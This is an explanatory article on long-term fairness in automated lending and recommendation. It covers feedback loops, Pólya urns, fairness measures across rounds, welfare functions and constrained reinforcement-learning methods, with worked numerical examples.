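# Keeping recommendations and decisions fair over time with reinforcement learning and causal models

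## Why can decisions that are fair one at a time become unfair over time?

Long-term fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups over many rounds, when each decision changes the people or items that later decisions are about. It grew out of algorithmic fairness, the study of unjustified differences in how software treats people of different race, sex or age. Most of that research measures these differences on one batch of data. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this approach static fairness because it assumes the population is fixed. But in lending, hiring, policing and online recommendation, the population changes. A borrower who repays a loan has a better credit record next year, and a borrower who defaults has a worse one. A song that a streaming service promotes today has more plays tomorrow,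 and the service uses play counts to decide what to promote.

A lender and a video recommender can each pass a fairness check in every round while a gap grows between groups of applicants or between equally good videos. The lender receives applications from two groups, A and B, and group A has lower credit scores on average. The recommender chooses which of many videos to show each viewer, and the makers of those videos depend on being seen.

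### Fairness in a single round

Group fairness compares averages across groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B).

Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison only among qualified people, meaning those with the trait that the decision is supposed to track. For a lender that trait is the ability to repay:

P(accepted | would repay, group A) = P(accepted | would repay, group B).

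Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can conflict. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in A and 80 in B would repay. The lender accepts 40 applicants from each group, all of whom would repay. Demographic parity holds because both groups have the same acceptance rate. But the lender has accepted 80 percent of the applicants in A who would repay and only 50 percent of those in B, so equality of opportunity fails.

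Recommender systems distribute exposure, which is how often an item is shown to users. Demographic parity here means that, for example, videos by men and videos by women get equal exposure on average. In either setting, the disparity is the difference between two groups on the chosen measure.

### Decisions that change the next state

Researchers usually describe repeated decisions in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The state describes a person, group or item at one step, such as a credit score for the lender, or a viewing history and view counts for the recommender. The action is what the system does, such as granting a loan or showing a video. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Each action brings an immediate reward (the lender's profit, a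 completed view) and a transition to a new state. The dynamics are the rules that govern these transitions.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts these parts together under one condition: the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the path that led there makes no difference. The usual goal is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards

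r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) explains that the discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 1 that arrives ten rounds from now counts as about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the present round counts, so a lender with that objective ignores how its loans affect later scores. Looking further ahead does not make a policy fair, however, because the return does not distinguish between groups. Gajane and colleagues point out that it is easy to build policies that earn the best possible rewards but are unacceptably unfair.

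Estimates of these dynamics from past data can also be misleading. People who received loans may have higher scores afterwards partly because the bank picked people who were already doing well. A structural causal model separates the bank's selection from the loan's effect. It has one equation for each variable, and researchers draw it as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Here, income affects the score, the score affects the decision, the decision and income affect repayment, and repayment affects the next score. An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, as if the bank accepted every applicant. A soft intervention replaces the rule behind a variable, for example by lowering the bank's cut-off from 700 to 650. Researchers can then use the altered equations to predict how the new policy would affect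 later scores, which they cannot do just by comparing past borrowers with rejected applicants.

### How an equal lending rate can lower a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out one turn of the lending loop in full. In their model an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x). The bank's expected gain from a loan and the borrower's expected change in score are

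u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)) and Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Here u₊ is the bank's profit if the borrower repays, u₋ is its loss if the borrower defaults, and c₊ and c₋ are the corresponding changes in the borrower's score. Rejected applicants keep the same score on average.

In the paper's simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is 225ρ − 150 points, which is positive when ρ is above 2/3. In one of the simulation's two settings, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment. If the gain is 1, the bank's expected profit is 5ρ − 4, which is positive only when ρ is above 0.8. Applicants with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8 would therefore gain on average from loans the bank does not want to make. At 0.7, for example, the applicant would gain 7.5 points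 on average and the bank would lose 0.5. Below 2/3, both would lose on average. If the bank accepts an applicant at 0.5 to meet a parity rule, the bank would lose 1.5 on average and the applicant would lose 37.5 points.

The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, and the effect on a whole group depends on how many of its members receive loans. In an invented group A, 20 of every 100 members repay with probability 0.9, another 20 with probability 0.7, and the remaining 60 with probability 0.5.

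| Loans per 100 members of A | Change in A's mean score | Bank's expected profit on those loans |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40 | +12 | 0 |
| 44 | +10.5 | −6 |
| 72 | 0 | −48 |
| 80 | −3 | −60 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of mean score change against lending rate the outcome curve. They prove that it is concave when a loan helps high scorers more than low scorers, so it can rise to a single peak and then fall. A group improves when its mean score rises, stagnates when it stays level, and declines, or suffers active harm, when it falls. A policy does relative harm if it leaves the group worse off than maximising profit would. In the invented group A, a profit-maximising bank makes 20 loans. Making between 20 and 44 loans is better for A, making more than 44 does relative harm, and making more than 72 does active harm.

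Now suppose that 80 of every 100 members of B repay with probability 0.9 and the other 20 with probability 0.5, and that A makes up 18 percent of all applicants. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20 percent of A and 80 percent of B. Demographic parity requires it to lend to both groups at the same rate. Cutting B's rate to 20 percent would lose the bank most of its profitable loans, so the cheapest way to comply is to raise A's rate to 80 percent. A's mean score then falls by 3 points while B's rises by 42. The acceptance rates are equal, but the gap between the groups' mean scores has widened by 45 points, compared with 31.5 without the parity rule.

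The outcome for A depends heavily on group size. If A made up 40 percent of applicants, the bank would choose a common rate of 40 percent, which is the best rate for A. The paper's general results also depend on group size. Demographic parity improves on profit maximisation for some range of group sizes, provided the bank's unconstrained rate for A leaves room for improvement. It does active harm when A is a small enough minority and lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's scores. Profit maximisation alone never does active harm in the model, as long as any loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. The example meets this condition because 0.8 is above 2/3.

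Suppose the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's sits lower, and repayment rises in a straight line with the score. Liu and colleagues find conditions under which demographic parity then does active harm while equality of opportunity brings improvement. They also find that equality of opportunity can make the bank lend less to A than it would with no fairness rule. This happens when repayment probabilities vary widely within A. For example, imagine that 30 percent of A repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, while half of B repay with probability 0.9 and half with 0.6. A profit-maximising bank lends to a smaller share of A than of B (30 percent against 50), yet it reaches 89 percent of A's expected repayers and only 60 percent of B's. Equalising the shares of expected repayers reached reduces lending to A. The two criteria therefore can't be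 ranked in general without the full score distributions.

The paper then applies the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that is 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowers the Black group's mean score, while equality of opportunity and plain profit maximisation do not. When the loss is ten times the profit, none of the policies does active harm. The bank then breaks even only if the probability of repayment is about 0.91, so it lends sparingly to both groups, and the equal approval rate required by demographic parity stays below the level at which scores begin to fall.

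The scores and repayment rates in that exercise come from real records, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The data don't record how loans changed these borrowers' scores, so the simulation shows that harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but not how often it occurs. The result also depends on how a refusal affects an applicant's score. If a refusal lowered it by 40 points, perhaps because the applicant turned to a more expensive lender, the loan that lowers it by 37.5 points would be the lesser harm. Liu and colleagues show how to add such an effect, though they judge that a denied credit application does little to a score compared with a default. They also find that a bank that underestimates A's scores lends too little to A, which widens the range in which a fairness rule helps.

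They analyze only one round, arguing that over longer periods other economic changes might outweigh the effect of lending. Later researchers have simulated similar loops over many rounds. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the original model to study when a fairer policy also leaves the lender better off.

### How early luck can decide which video people see

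The lender's problem arose because its rule ignored how loans affect borrowers. A recommender can produce a lasting gap even when the two sides start equal and no action harms anyone directly. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which Pemantle (2007) describes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

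Suppose an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two equally good videos. Each ball represents a recorded view, and each video starts with one. The recommender picks a video with probability equal to its share of the balls, the viewer watches it, and a ball of its colour is added. Each round looks fair on its own because each video gets exposure in proportion to its recorded views, and its expected share after the next view equals its current share. Before the first recommendation, each video's expected share of all future exposure is half.

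The actual shares behave quite differently from that average. After one view the count is 2 to 1, and the leading video has a two-thirds chance of getting the next view too. After two views the red count is 1, 2 or 3 out of 4, each with probability 1/3. The pattern continues. After n views, any particular order of draws with k reds has probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders. The product is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. Every possible split of the views is equally likely, and in the limit the red video's share of exposure is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There is an even chance that one of the two videos ends up with more than three quarters of all exposure, and a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up with more than nine tenths.

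Early draws affect the final split far more than late ones. The video that gets the first view has a 75 percent chance of finishing with the majority. Once the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 black, the final share of red will probably fall within about five percentage points of 70 percent, because each new ball barely changes the proportion. Pemantle notes that economists call this lock-in. If the service started again with the same two videos, it would settle on a different split.

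How unequal recommendations become over time depends on how strongly past clicks affect them. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, considers a recommender with one user and two items that picks each item with probability proportional to its past clicks raised to a power q. The ordinary Pólya urn has q = 1. Suppose one item leads by 90 clicks to 10. With q = 0.5, it gets the next click with probability 0.75, which is below its current share of 0.9, and the two shares even out over time. With q = 2, the probability is about 0.99, and one item eventually gets every click. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general condition for such a monopoly. If a colour with x balls is drawn with probability proportional to W(x), and the sum of 1/W(x) over all x is finite, then eventually only one colour is drawn.

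Under proportional feedback, even a small difference in quality can let one option dominate the record. Suppose viewers finish one video 51 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and only finished views add a ball. The better video's share of the record then tends to one. It deserves to be ahead, but hardly by that much. Franchini applies the same mathematics to a model of predictive policing in which patrols go to two districts in proportion to recorded incidents, and only incidents that patrols discover enter the record. If each visit to one district is slightly more likely to uncover an incident, that district's share of the record tends to one.

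Real recommenders are more complicated than an urn, because they draw on similarities between users, and viewers who see too little that they like may leave. Still, studies of working algorithms also find a bias towards popular items. *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (2020) compares how many users had rated an item with how many received it as a recommendation. Some items that about 40 percent of users had rated were recommended to about 70 percent. One of the four algorithms tested, a form of matrix factorisation (which predicts tastes from a compressed table of past ratings), showed no such link with popularity, but the test covered only a single round. When *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) ran a basic matrix-factorisation recommender through repeated rounds, the bias towards popular items grew quickly and came close to that of a system that simply shows everyone the most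 popular items. The two experiments used different versions of the method, so they do not contradict each other, but a single-round test would have given little sign of the growth found over repeated rounds.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring at a single point in time can suggest even the wrong direction of change. The researchers simulated shoppers and listeners, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a user either picked from the recommender's list, with a fixed probability, or chose independently, and the recommender retrained on the results at regular intervals. Users who relied more on recommendations seemed to consume a wider variety of items when the researchers compared the end points of different runs. Within each run, however,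 each user's variety shrank over time, with every recommender and on both datasets. Demand across all users often became more concentrated on popular items, though this varied with the algorithm and the market. Some of this concentration comes from the simulation's assumptions about users, because 40 percent of the items they consider when choosing independently are the most popular ones.

### What a method must do

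The lender needs an estimate of how a loan affects the person who receives it, and an objective that counts this effect. Liu and colleagues sketch a policy that raises A's mean score as much as possible while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. The solution is again a cut-off, with the bank lending to A until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or has given up the set amount. In the invented population, the peak is at 40 loans per 100 members, which costs the bank 10 units of profit compared with its own preferred policy. Demographic parity cost it 70 on the same group and left A's scores lower. But Liu and colleagues' policy improves A's scores without equalising anything, so B may still pull further ahead. A method for long-term fairness therefore needs a model of how decisions affect people and a target for which disparity should shrink, and by when.

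The recommender needs something to counteract an accumulated lead. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds α balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number β of the other colour. In the long run the shares return to one half, however lopsided the early draws were, even if α is 1,000 and β is 1. But this can be very slow, because the expected distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −2β/(α + β), where n is the number of draws. With nine balls for the video shown and one for the other, the number of views has to grow 32-fold to halve the expected gap. With 1,000 and 1, it has to grow by a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁰, which is more views than any service will ever have. The correction has to be strong enough to work while the makers of the neglected video are still in business.

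If the videos are not equally good, a stronger correction will sometimes make the recommender show people the one they like less. Finding out whether the videos are equally good requires showing the neglected one often enough to compare them. The lender has the same problem, but testing does more harm. It can learn whether people below its cut-off would repay only by lending to some of them, and each default takes 150 points off the borrower's score.

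## What has to stay equal over many steps?

Long-term fairness has no agreed measure. A lender could try to equalise groups' acceptance rates in each round or over several years, the total benefit they receive, or the credit scores they end up with. The same decisions can look equal on one measure and very unequal on another.

### Equal rates in every round, or on balance

Let dₜ be the disparity in round t, for example group A's acceptance rate minus group B's. The most direct way to extend static fairness is to limit the disparity in every round:

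|dₜ| ≤ ε for every t.

With ε = 0.05, a lender must keep the two rates within five percentage points of each other, but it may still favour B by five points in every round for twenty years. The rule also places no limit on how lending changes applicants' scores, so it allows the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues found, where equal lending rates lowered one group's mean score.

A looser rule limits the expected discounted sum of the disparities:

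|E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]| ≤ ε.

This rule suits a constrained MDP, in which the policy must also keep the expected total of some cost below a limit. But it lets opposite disparities cancel. If γ = 1 and A's rate is 0.2 higher on Monday and 0.2 lower on Tuesday, the sum is zero. That seems right for two children who take turns with a toy, but wrong for loans if the people refused on Monday are not the people accepted on Tuesday. Adding up absolute or squared disparities prevents the cancelling, and gives 0.4 or 0.08 in this example. Discounting means that a later disparity must be larger to cancel an earlier one. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a disparity of +0.2 today takes one of −0.22 in the next round, or −0.57 ten rounds from now.

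### Adding up people before dividing

Even when the rates match in every round, the totals can be far apart. Suppose a service receives these qualified applicants over two days:

| | Day one | Day two | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A served | 90 of 100 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 91 of 110 (83%) |
| Group B served | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

Any measure that compares daily rates shows no disparity, even though A's members were nearly five times as likely to be served, because most of them applied on the day with more places. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in separate batches of data disappears or reverses when the batches are combined.

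Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, propose a measure that detects this gap, called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate. Each group has a demand Dₜ in round t, such as the number of qualified applicants, and a supply Sₜ, such as the number of them who are accepted. The measure adds up each quantity over time and only then divides:

benefit rate of a group = E[S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …] / E[D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …].

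The bias is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. In the example, it is 0.65 without discounting. Counting only qualified people makes this measure a long-term version of equality of opportunity, while counting all applicants makes it a long-term version of demographic parity.

Xu and colleagues argue that measures based on daily rates also discriminate within a group. One extra place for A raises its rate by one percentage point on day one and by ten points on day two. A system designed to raise A's daily rates would therefore favor people who apply on quiet days. The benefit rate counts every place equally when there is no discounting.

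But a gap in benefit rates can arise even if the service treats no one badly. Suppose it has 99 places on day one and 11 on day two, and cannot move places between days. Even if B's applicants get every place they can use, B receives only 21 places and A receives 89. Almost all of the gap comes from the number of places available each day. If an outside funder sets that number, equal daily rates may be the fairest option, since anything else means refusing some of A's applicants because other members of A applied on a day with more places. If the service itself opens more places when A applies, the gap in benefit rates reflects a bias that does not appear in the daily rates.

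To reduce the bias, Xu and colleagues train a policy to maximise η − αb², where η is the return, b is the bias and α sets how much the bias matters. Methods for constrained MDPs cannot handle b directly, because a ratio of two sums is not itself a sum of rewards. But total supply S and total demand D are both ordinary returns, so standard methods can estimate how a small change in the policy would affect each of them. The quotient rule then gives the effect on the rate:

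change in S/D = (change in S)/D − S × (change in D)/D².

For group B in the example, serving one more of the existing applicants raises the rate by 0.91 percentage points, while adding an applicant who goes unserved lowers it by 0.16 points. The algorithm, ELBERT-PO, uses these effects to penalise actions that widen the gap. It then updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

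The researchers tested ELBERT-PO in three simulations. In the first, a bank considers one applicant at a time, and repayments raise the scores of the borrower's group. In the second, a health agency vaccinates at most one person per step in a social network, and the benefit rate is the number of vaccinations per new infection. In the third, a controller divides 30 units of attention among five sites, and the benefit rate is the share of incidents it discovers. They compared ELBERT-PO with plain PPO and two fairness-aware versions of PPO, one that penalises the bias so far and one that discourages the bias from growing at the next step.

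ELBERT-PO reduced the bias to 0.02 in the lending test, 87.5 percent lower than with plain PPO and over 75 percent lower than with the other two methods. In the vaccination test it reduced the bias to 0.01. Penalising past bias worked equally well there but earned much less reward. In the attention test ELBERT-PO had both the lowest bias and the highest reward. However, the researchers had made the vaccination and attention simulations harder after finding little difference between the methods in the original versions. In the original attention test, even plain PPO had a bias of only about 0.05.

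A benefit rate can also rise because demand falls. Suppose a bank lends to 50 of B's 100 qualified members each year. If 20 of the others lose their qualification, the same 50 loans reach 62.5 percent of the 80 who are still qualified. In the lending simulation, the number of qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group fell slightly under all three fairness-aware methods, though ELBERT-PO also gave the group many more loans. In the attention simulation, the bias shrank largely because incidents became rarer at the worst-served site and more common at the best-served one. Xu and colleagues show how to add a reward for keeping the number of qualified people high.

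### Equal returns

Acceptance rates do not show how much people gain from being accepted. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, compare the total benefit instead. They give each group its own MDP, with the same possible states and actions but perhaps different starting points, rewards and dynamics. Return parity requires

|η_A − η_B| ≤ ε,

where η_A and η_B are the two groups' expected returns. The meaning depends on the reward. If it is a user's rating of each recommendation, return parity asks for similar satisfaction across groups over time. If it is the lender's profit, the lender must earn the same from both groups, whether or not the loans help the borrowers. If it is a group's acceptance rate in each round, opposite disparities cancel again, and the two-day example passes.

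Return parity is sometimes impossible. Suppose people in a good state receive a reward of 1 in every round, people in a bad state receive nothing, and no decision can move anyone between the two states. With γ = 0.9, a group that starts in the good state has a return of 10 and a group that starts in the bad state has a return of 0, whatever the policy. Where parity is possible, a system can achieve it by making the better-off group worse off.

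Chi and colleagues prove that the return gap between groups is bounded by differences in their reward functions, the policies applied to them, and the states they visit. If the groups share a policy and a reward function, only the difference in visited states matters. The researchers therefore trained a recommender to represent the two groups' states in similar ways. In simulations based on film and book ratings, this reduced the gap in satisfaction but also lowered overall satisfaction.

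### Equal states and equal effort

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, define long-term fairness as groups having the same distribution of features, such as credit scores, after many rounds. They measure the difference between groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in score that would turn one distribution into the other, because groups with equal mean scores can still fare differently. For example, if half of group A scores 500 and half scores 700, while everyone in group B scores 600, the means are equal, but a bank with a cut-off of 650 would accept half of A and nobody in B. The Wasserstein distance between these groups is 100 points.

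A target for the final state doesn't restrict how people reach it. A bank could meet the target even if it refused loans to one group for years, or if it closed the gap by letting the higher scores fall. Researchers who use causal models have proposed related targets, including qualification gain parity and tier balancing.

Gohar and colleagues describe another family of measures, which ask how hard it is for rejected people to qualify. Equal recourse compares the average improvement that rejected members of each group need, so a few people who are very far from qualifying can distort it. Equal improvability compares the share of rejected people in each group who could qualify with a limited effort. Bounded-effort fairness counts the same people, but as a share of the whole group. Suppose A and B have 100 members each, and the bank rejects 50 from A and 20 from B. Of those rejected, 10 from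 A and 4 from B are within 20 points of the cut-off. For an effort of 20 points, equal improvability holds because the share is 20 percent of rejected people in both groups, but bounded-effort fairness fails because the shares are 10 percent of A and 4 percent of B.

### Equal exposure

For a recommender, the natural long-term measure is the number of times each group's items appear, divided by the number of items in it. But actual exposure can differ greatly from expected exposure. In the Pólya urn, the two videos have equal expected exposure, yet one often ends up far ahead. To prevent this, the service has to limit the expected size of the gap, E|exposure₁ − exposure₂|, instead of the gap between the expected exposures.

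Equal exposure also differs from equal benefit. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) simulates an online store that chooses which of seven products to advertise. The paper describes fairness as balance in how often each product is advertised, but its algorithms receive a reward when an advertised product sells. If one product sells after 10 percent of its advertisements and another after 5 percent, equal sales require twice as many advertisements for the second product.

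### Welfare functions

A limit on the gap between groups does not distinguish helping the worse-off from harming the better-off. A welfare function does, because it scores the whole list of returns v₁, …, vₙ. The utilitarian function adds them up, the max-min function takes the lowest, and Nash welfare multiplies them. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

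G(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎ and w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

Suppose three policies give two users returns of (5, 5), (10, 6) and (20, 4). A rule that minimises the gap selects (5, 5), although both users would get more under (10, 6). Max-min selects (10, 6), and the utilitarian sum selects (20, 4). A Gini rule with weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off user scores the policies 5, 6.8 and 7.2, so it also selects (20, 4). With these weights, a gain of more than four units for the better-off user outweighs a one-unit loss for the worse-off user. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would select (10, 6).

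Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, chose the generalised Gini function because it satisfies three principles. Its value rises with any change that helps someone and harms nobody, does not depend on which user receives which return, and rises when a better-off user transfers some return to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. The function approaches max-min when almost all the weight is on the lowest return, and the utilitarian sum when the weights are nearly equal.

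They adapted standard reinforcement-learning algorithms to maximise the Gini score. The tests involved protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. The adapted algorithms produced more even results in all three tests, but worse averages in the species and traffic tests. None of the tests involved demographic groups. A lender would also have to decide whether each group or each applicant counts as one entry in the list.

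Finding the best policy for the generalised Gini function can take a lot of computation. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an efficient planning method for max-min welfare, but its method for the Gini function needs a constraint for every ordering of the users, or about 3.6 million constraints for ten users.

### When fairness depends on the past

The dynamics of an MDP depend only on the present state and action, but fairness often depends on the history of states and actions. If a parent gives one child a doughnut and the child eats it, nothing in the kitchen shows whose turn is next. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call such fairness non-Markovian.

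Alamdari and colleagues introduce the problem with a delivery of 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. Another sends 10,000 to each country every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B has received nothing after two months, when an early dose might have saved lives. The paper distinguishes long-term fairness in a narrow sense, assessed only at the end, from periodic fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed at every step. Bounded fairness uses checkpoints that depend on events, such as the delivery of each million doses. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries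 into account.

Whether a policy needs memory depends on whether fairness applies to expected or actual totals. The 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues proves that a policy without memory can always achieve the best Gini score for expected returns if it can choose at random. For example, a parent who tosses a fair coin for each doughnut gives both children the same expected number, but after 100 doughnuts the actual totals differ by about eight on average. Taking turns keeps the difference to at most one, but the parent has to remember who had the last doughnut.

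Counting past rewards can also change which choice is fairest. In an example from the 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues, two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the final action can give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other. If only future rewards count, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5, so the even split is fairer. If past rewards count too, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so giving everything to the second user is fairer.

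The usual remedy is to add a record of the past to the state, such as the number of doughnuts each child has had, so that standard reinforcement-learning methods apply again. Alamdari and colleagues also speed up learning by replaying each experience as if the record had held different numbers. Their algorithm, FairQCM, gave a fairer distribution than other methods with memory in a simulated doughnut shop with five customers and in a lending simulation where every method met the bank's profit target. For lending, they compared the number of loans each group received, which matches demographic parity only if the groups have equal numbers of applicants.

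A full record becomes unwieldy over long periods. After 1,000 rounds with up to one unit per person per round, a table that tracks five people's totals to the nearest unit needs about 10¹⁵ entries. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let past benefits fade instead:

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is the benefit in round t and γₚ is a discount factor for the past. With γₚ = 0.9, Z never exceeds 10, so about 100,000 entries are enough however long the process runs. In their experiments, a learning system found fair policies with this fading record but failed with a full one as the number of rounds grew.

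Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting as fair. If Alice uses a service alone for ten rounds before Bob joins, a system that equalises lifetime totals may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. But if the service had been refusing Bob all along, the formula for forgetting would still shrink his claim to 35 percent of its original size within ten rounds. They accept that a full record suits areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting past inequality matters.

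### Equal decisions or equal outcomes

One reason to require equal decisions is to protect the people who are applying now. A qualified applicant whom a bank refuses today gains nothing if members of the same group have better scores in ten years. An auditor can also check acceptance rates without predicting how loans will change anyone's behaviour. Hu and colleagues add that the law may require equal treatment throughout, as American rules against employment discrimination do. A stricter idea, meritocratic fairness, forbids a system from favouring one choice over another that has a higher long-run return.

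The case for equal outcomes is that equal decisions can preserve an unfair starting point. If past discrimination left A with lower scores, equal acceptance rates may not close the gap, as the lending example showed. Equal outcomes would also make it easier to choose between static measures, because once two groups have the same scores and the same repayment rate at each score, a single cut-off satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. But a lender aiming for equal outcomes has to predict the effects of its decisions, and in simulations the results of the two approaches depend on how people respond.

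The two aims conflict sharply in the earlier lending example. Lending to 40 percent of A is best for A and raises its mean score by 12 points. Lending to 40 percent of B raises B's mean score by 21 points, so equal decisions widen the gap by 9 points. To stop the gap from widening, the bank would have to lend to fewer than 23 percent of B. It would then refuse about 57 of every 100 members of B even though, on average, both they and the bank would gain from the loans.

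Hu and colleagues pursue both aims by requiring equal decisions in every round and training the policy to bring the score distributions together by the end. They report a workable balance in three simulated case studies. In the lending example, no choice of who gets a loan can achieve both, but help with repayment could. If that help raised the chance of repayment from 0.7 to 0.9 for the middle 20 percent of group A, lending to 40 percent of each group would raise both groups' mean scores by 21 points, so the gap would stop growing but would not close.

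## How are reinforcement-learning policies trained to allocate loans and other resources fairly?

Many methods for lending, vaccination and similar tasks start from the same constrained problem. A decision-maker looks for the policy π with the highest expected return η(π) among those that keep a long-term disparity D(π) within a limit ε:

maximise η(π) subject to D(π) ≤ ε.

For a lender, η might be discounted profit and D the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The lender could train an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on profit minus a fixed penalty for disparity, but it would have to guess how large the penalty should be. The policy exceeds the limit on D if the penalty is too small, and the lender gives up more profit than necessary if it is too large.

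### Adjusting the penalty during training

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty that changes as training goes on. The learner first improves the policy for the current penalty, using the objective

η(π) − λ(D(π) − ε).

It then updates the penalty by a rule called dual ascent, in which α is the step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(D(π) − ε)).

The penalty rises while the policy's disparity is above the limit and falls while it is below. The penalty never becomes negative, because a negative penalty would reward disparity.

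Suppose that without a fairness rule a lender earns 100 and accepts group B at a rate 30 percentage points higher than group A. Narrowing B's lead to g points reduces profit to 100 − 0.05(30 − g)², and the limit is 5 points. With a penalty of λ per point, the lender's best choice is g = 30 − 10λ. If α = 0.06, the first four updates are:

| λ | B's lead (points) | Profit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
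| 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 + 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 88.8 | 1.5 + 0.06 × 10 = 2.1 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 78.0 | 2.1 + 0.06 × 4 = 2.34 |
| 2.34 | 6.6 | 72.6 | 2.34 + 0.06 × 1.6 = 2.44 |

The penalty approaches 2.5, where B's lead is 5 points and profit is 68.75. This final multiplier is also roughly the profit the lender would gain by relaxing the limit from 5 points to 6.

If the step size α is too large, λ can oscillate. With α = 0.25, the first update would raise λ to 6.25, and the lender would favour A by 32.5 points. The next update would return λ to zero, and the cycle would repeat forever. The lender would need a second multiplier to limit A's lead as well.

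In practice, the learning algorithm has no formula for g, so it tries out a policy, estimates profit and disparity from the results, and changes the policy slightly before each update of λ. This works without a prior model of the dynamics, but the algorithm needs data on each applicant's group to measure the disparity.

Every policy in the table breaks the limit. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* that Lagrangian methods meet a constraint once the policy converges but may violate it during training. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but a bank that trained on real applicants would refuse them loans unequally in the early rounds. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead tries to respect the limit at every update.

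Sometimes no value of the penalty λ produces the right policy. Suppose the lender has only two options, one that earns 100 with a lead of 30 points for B and one that earns 60 with no lead. The first is better when λ is below 4/3 and the second when λ is above it, so the learner switches between them and never settles on a lead of 5 points. If the lender instead chooses at random, using the first option with probability 1/6, the expected lead is exactly 5 points and the expected profit is about 67.

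### Solving the problem exactly when the dynamics are known

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes the same decision every time it reaches the same state. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021) proves that this is not always true under a fairness constraint, so the best policy may have to make some decisions at random.

One approach gives the decision-maker and the individuals separate rewards. In lending, the bank's reward is its risk-adjusted profit, and an applicant's reward is 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. Demographic parity requires the discounted averages of the individual reward to be nearly equal for the two groups. Equality of opportunity applies the same requirement to people who were qualified at the start, including those who lose their qualification after a refusal.

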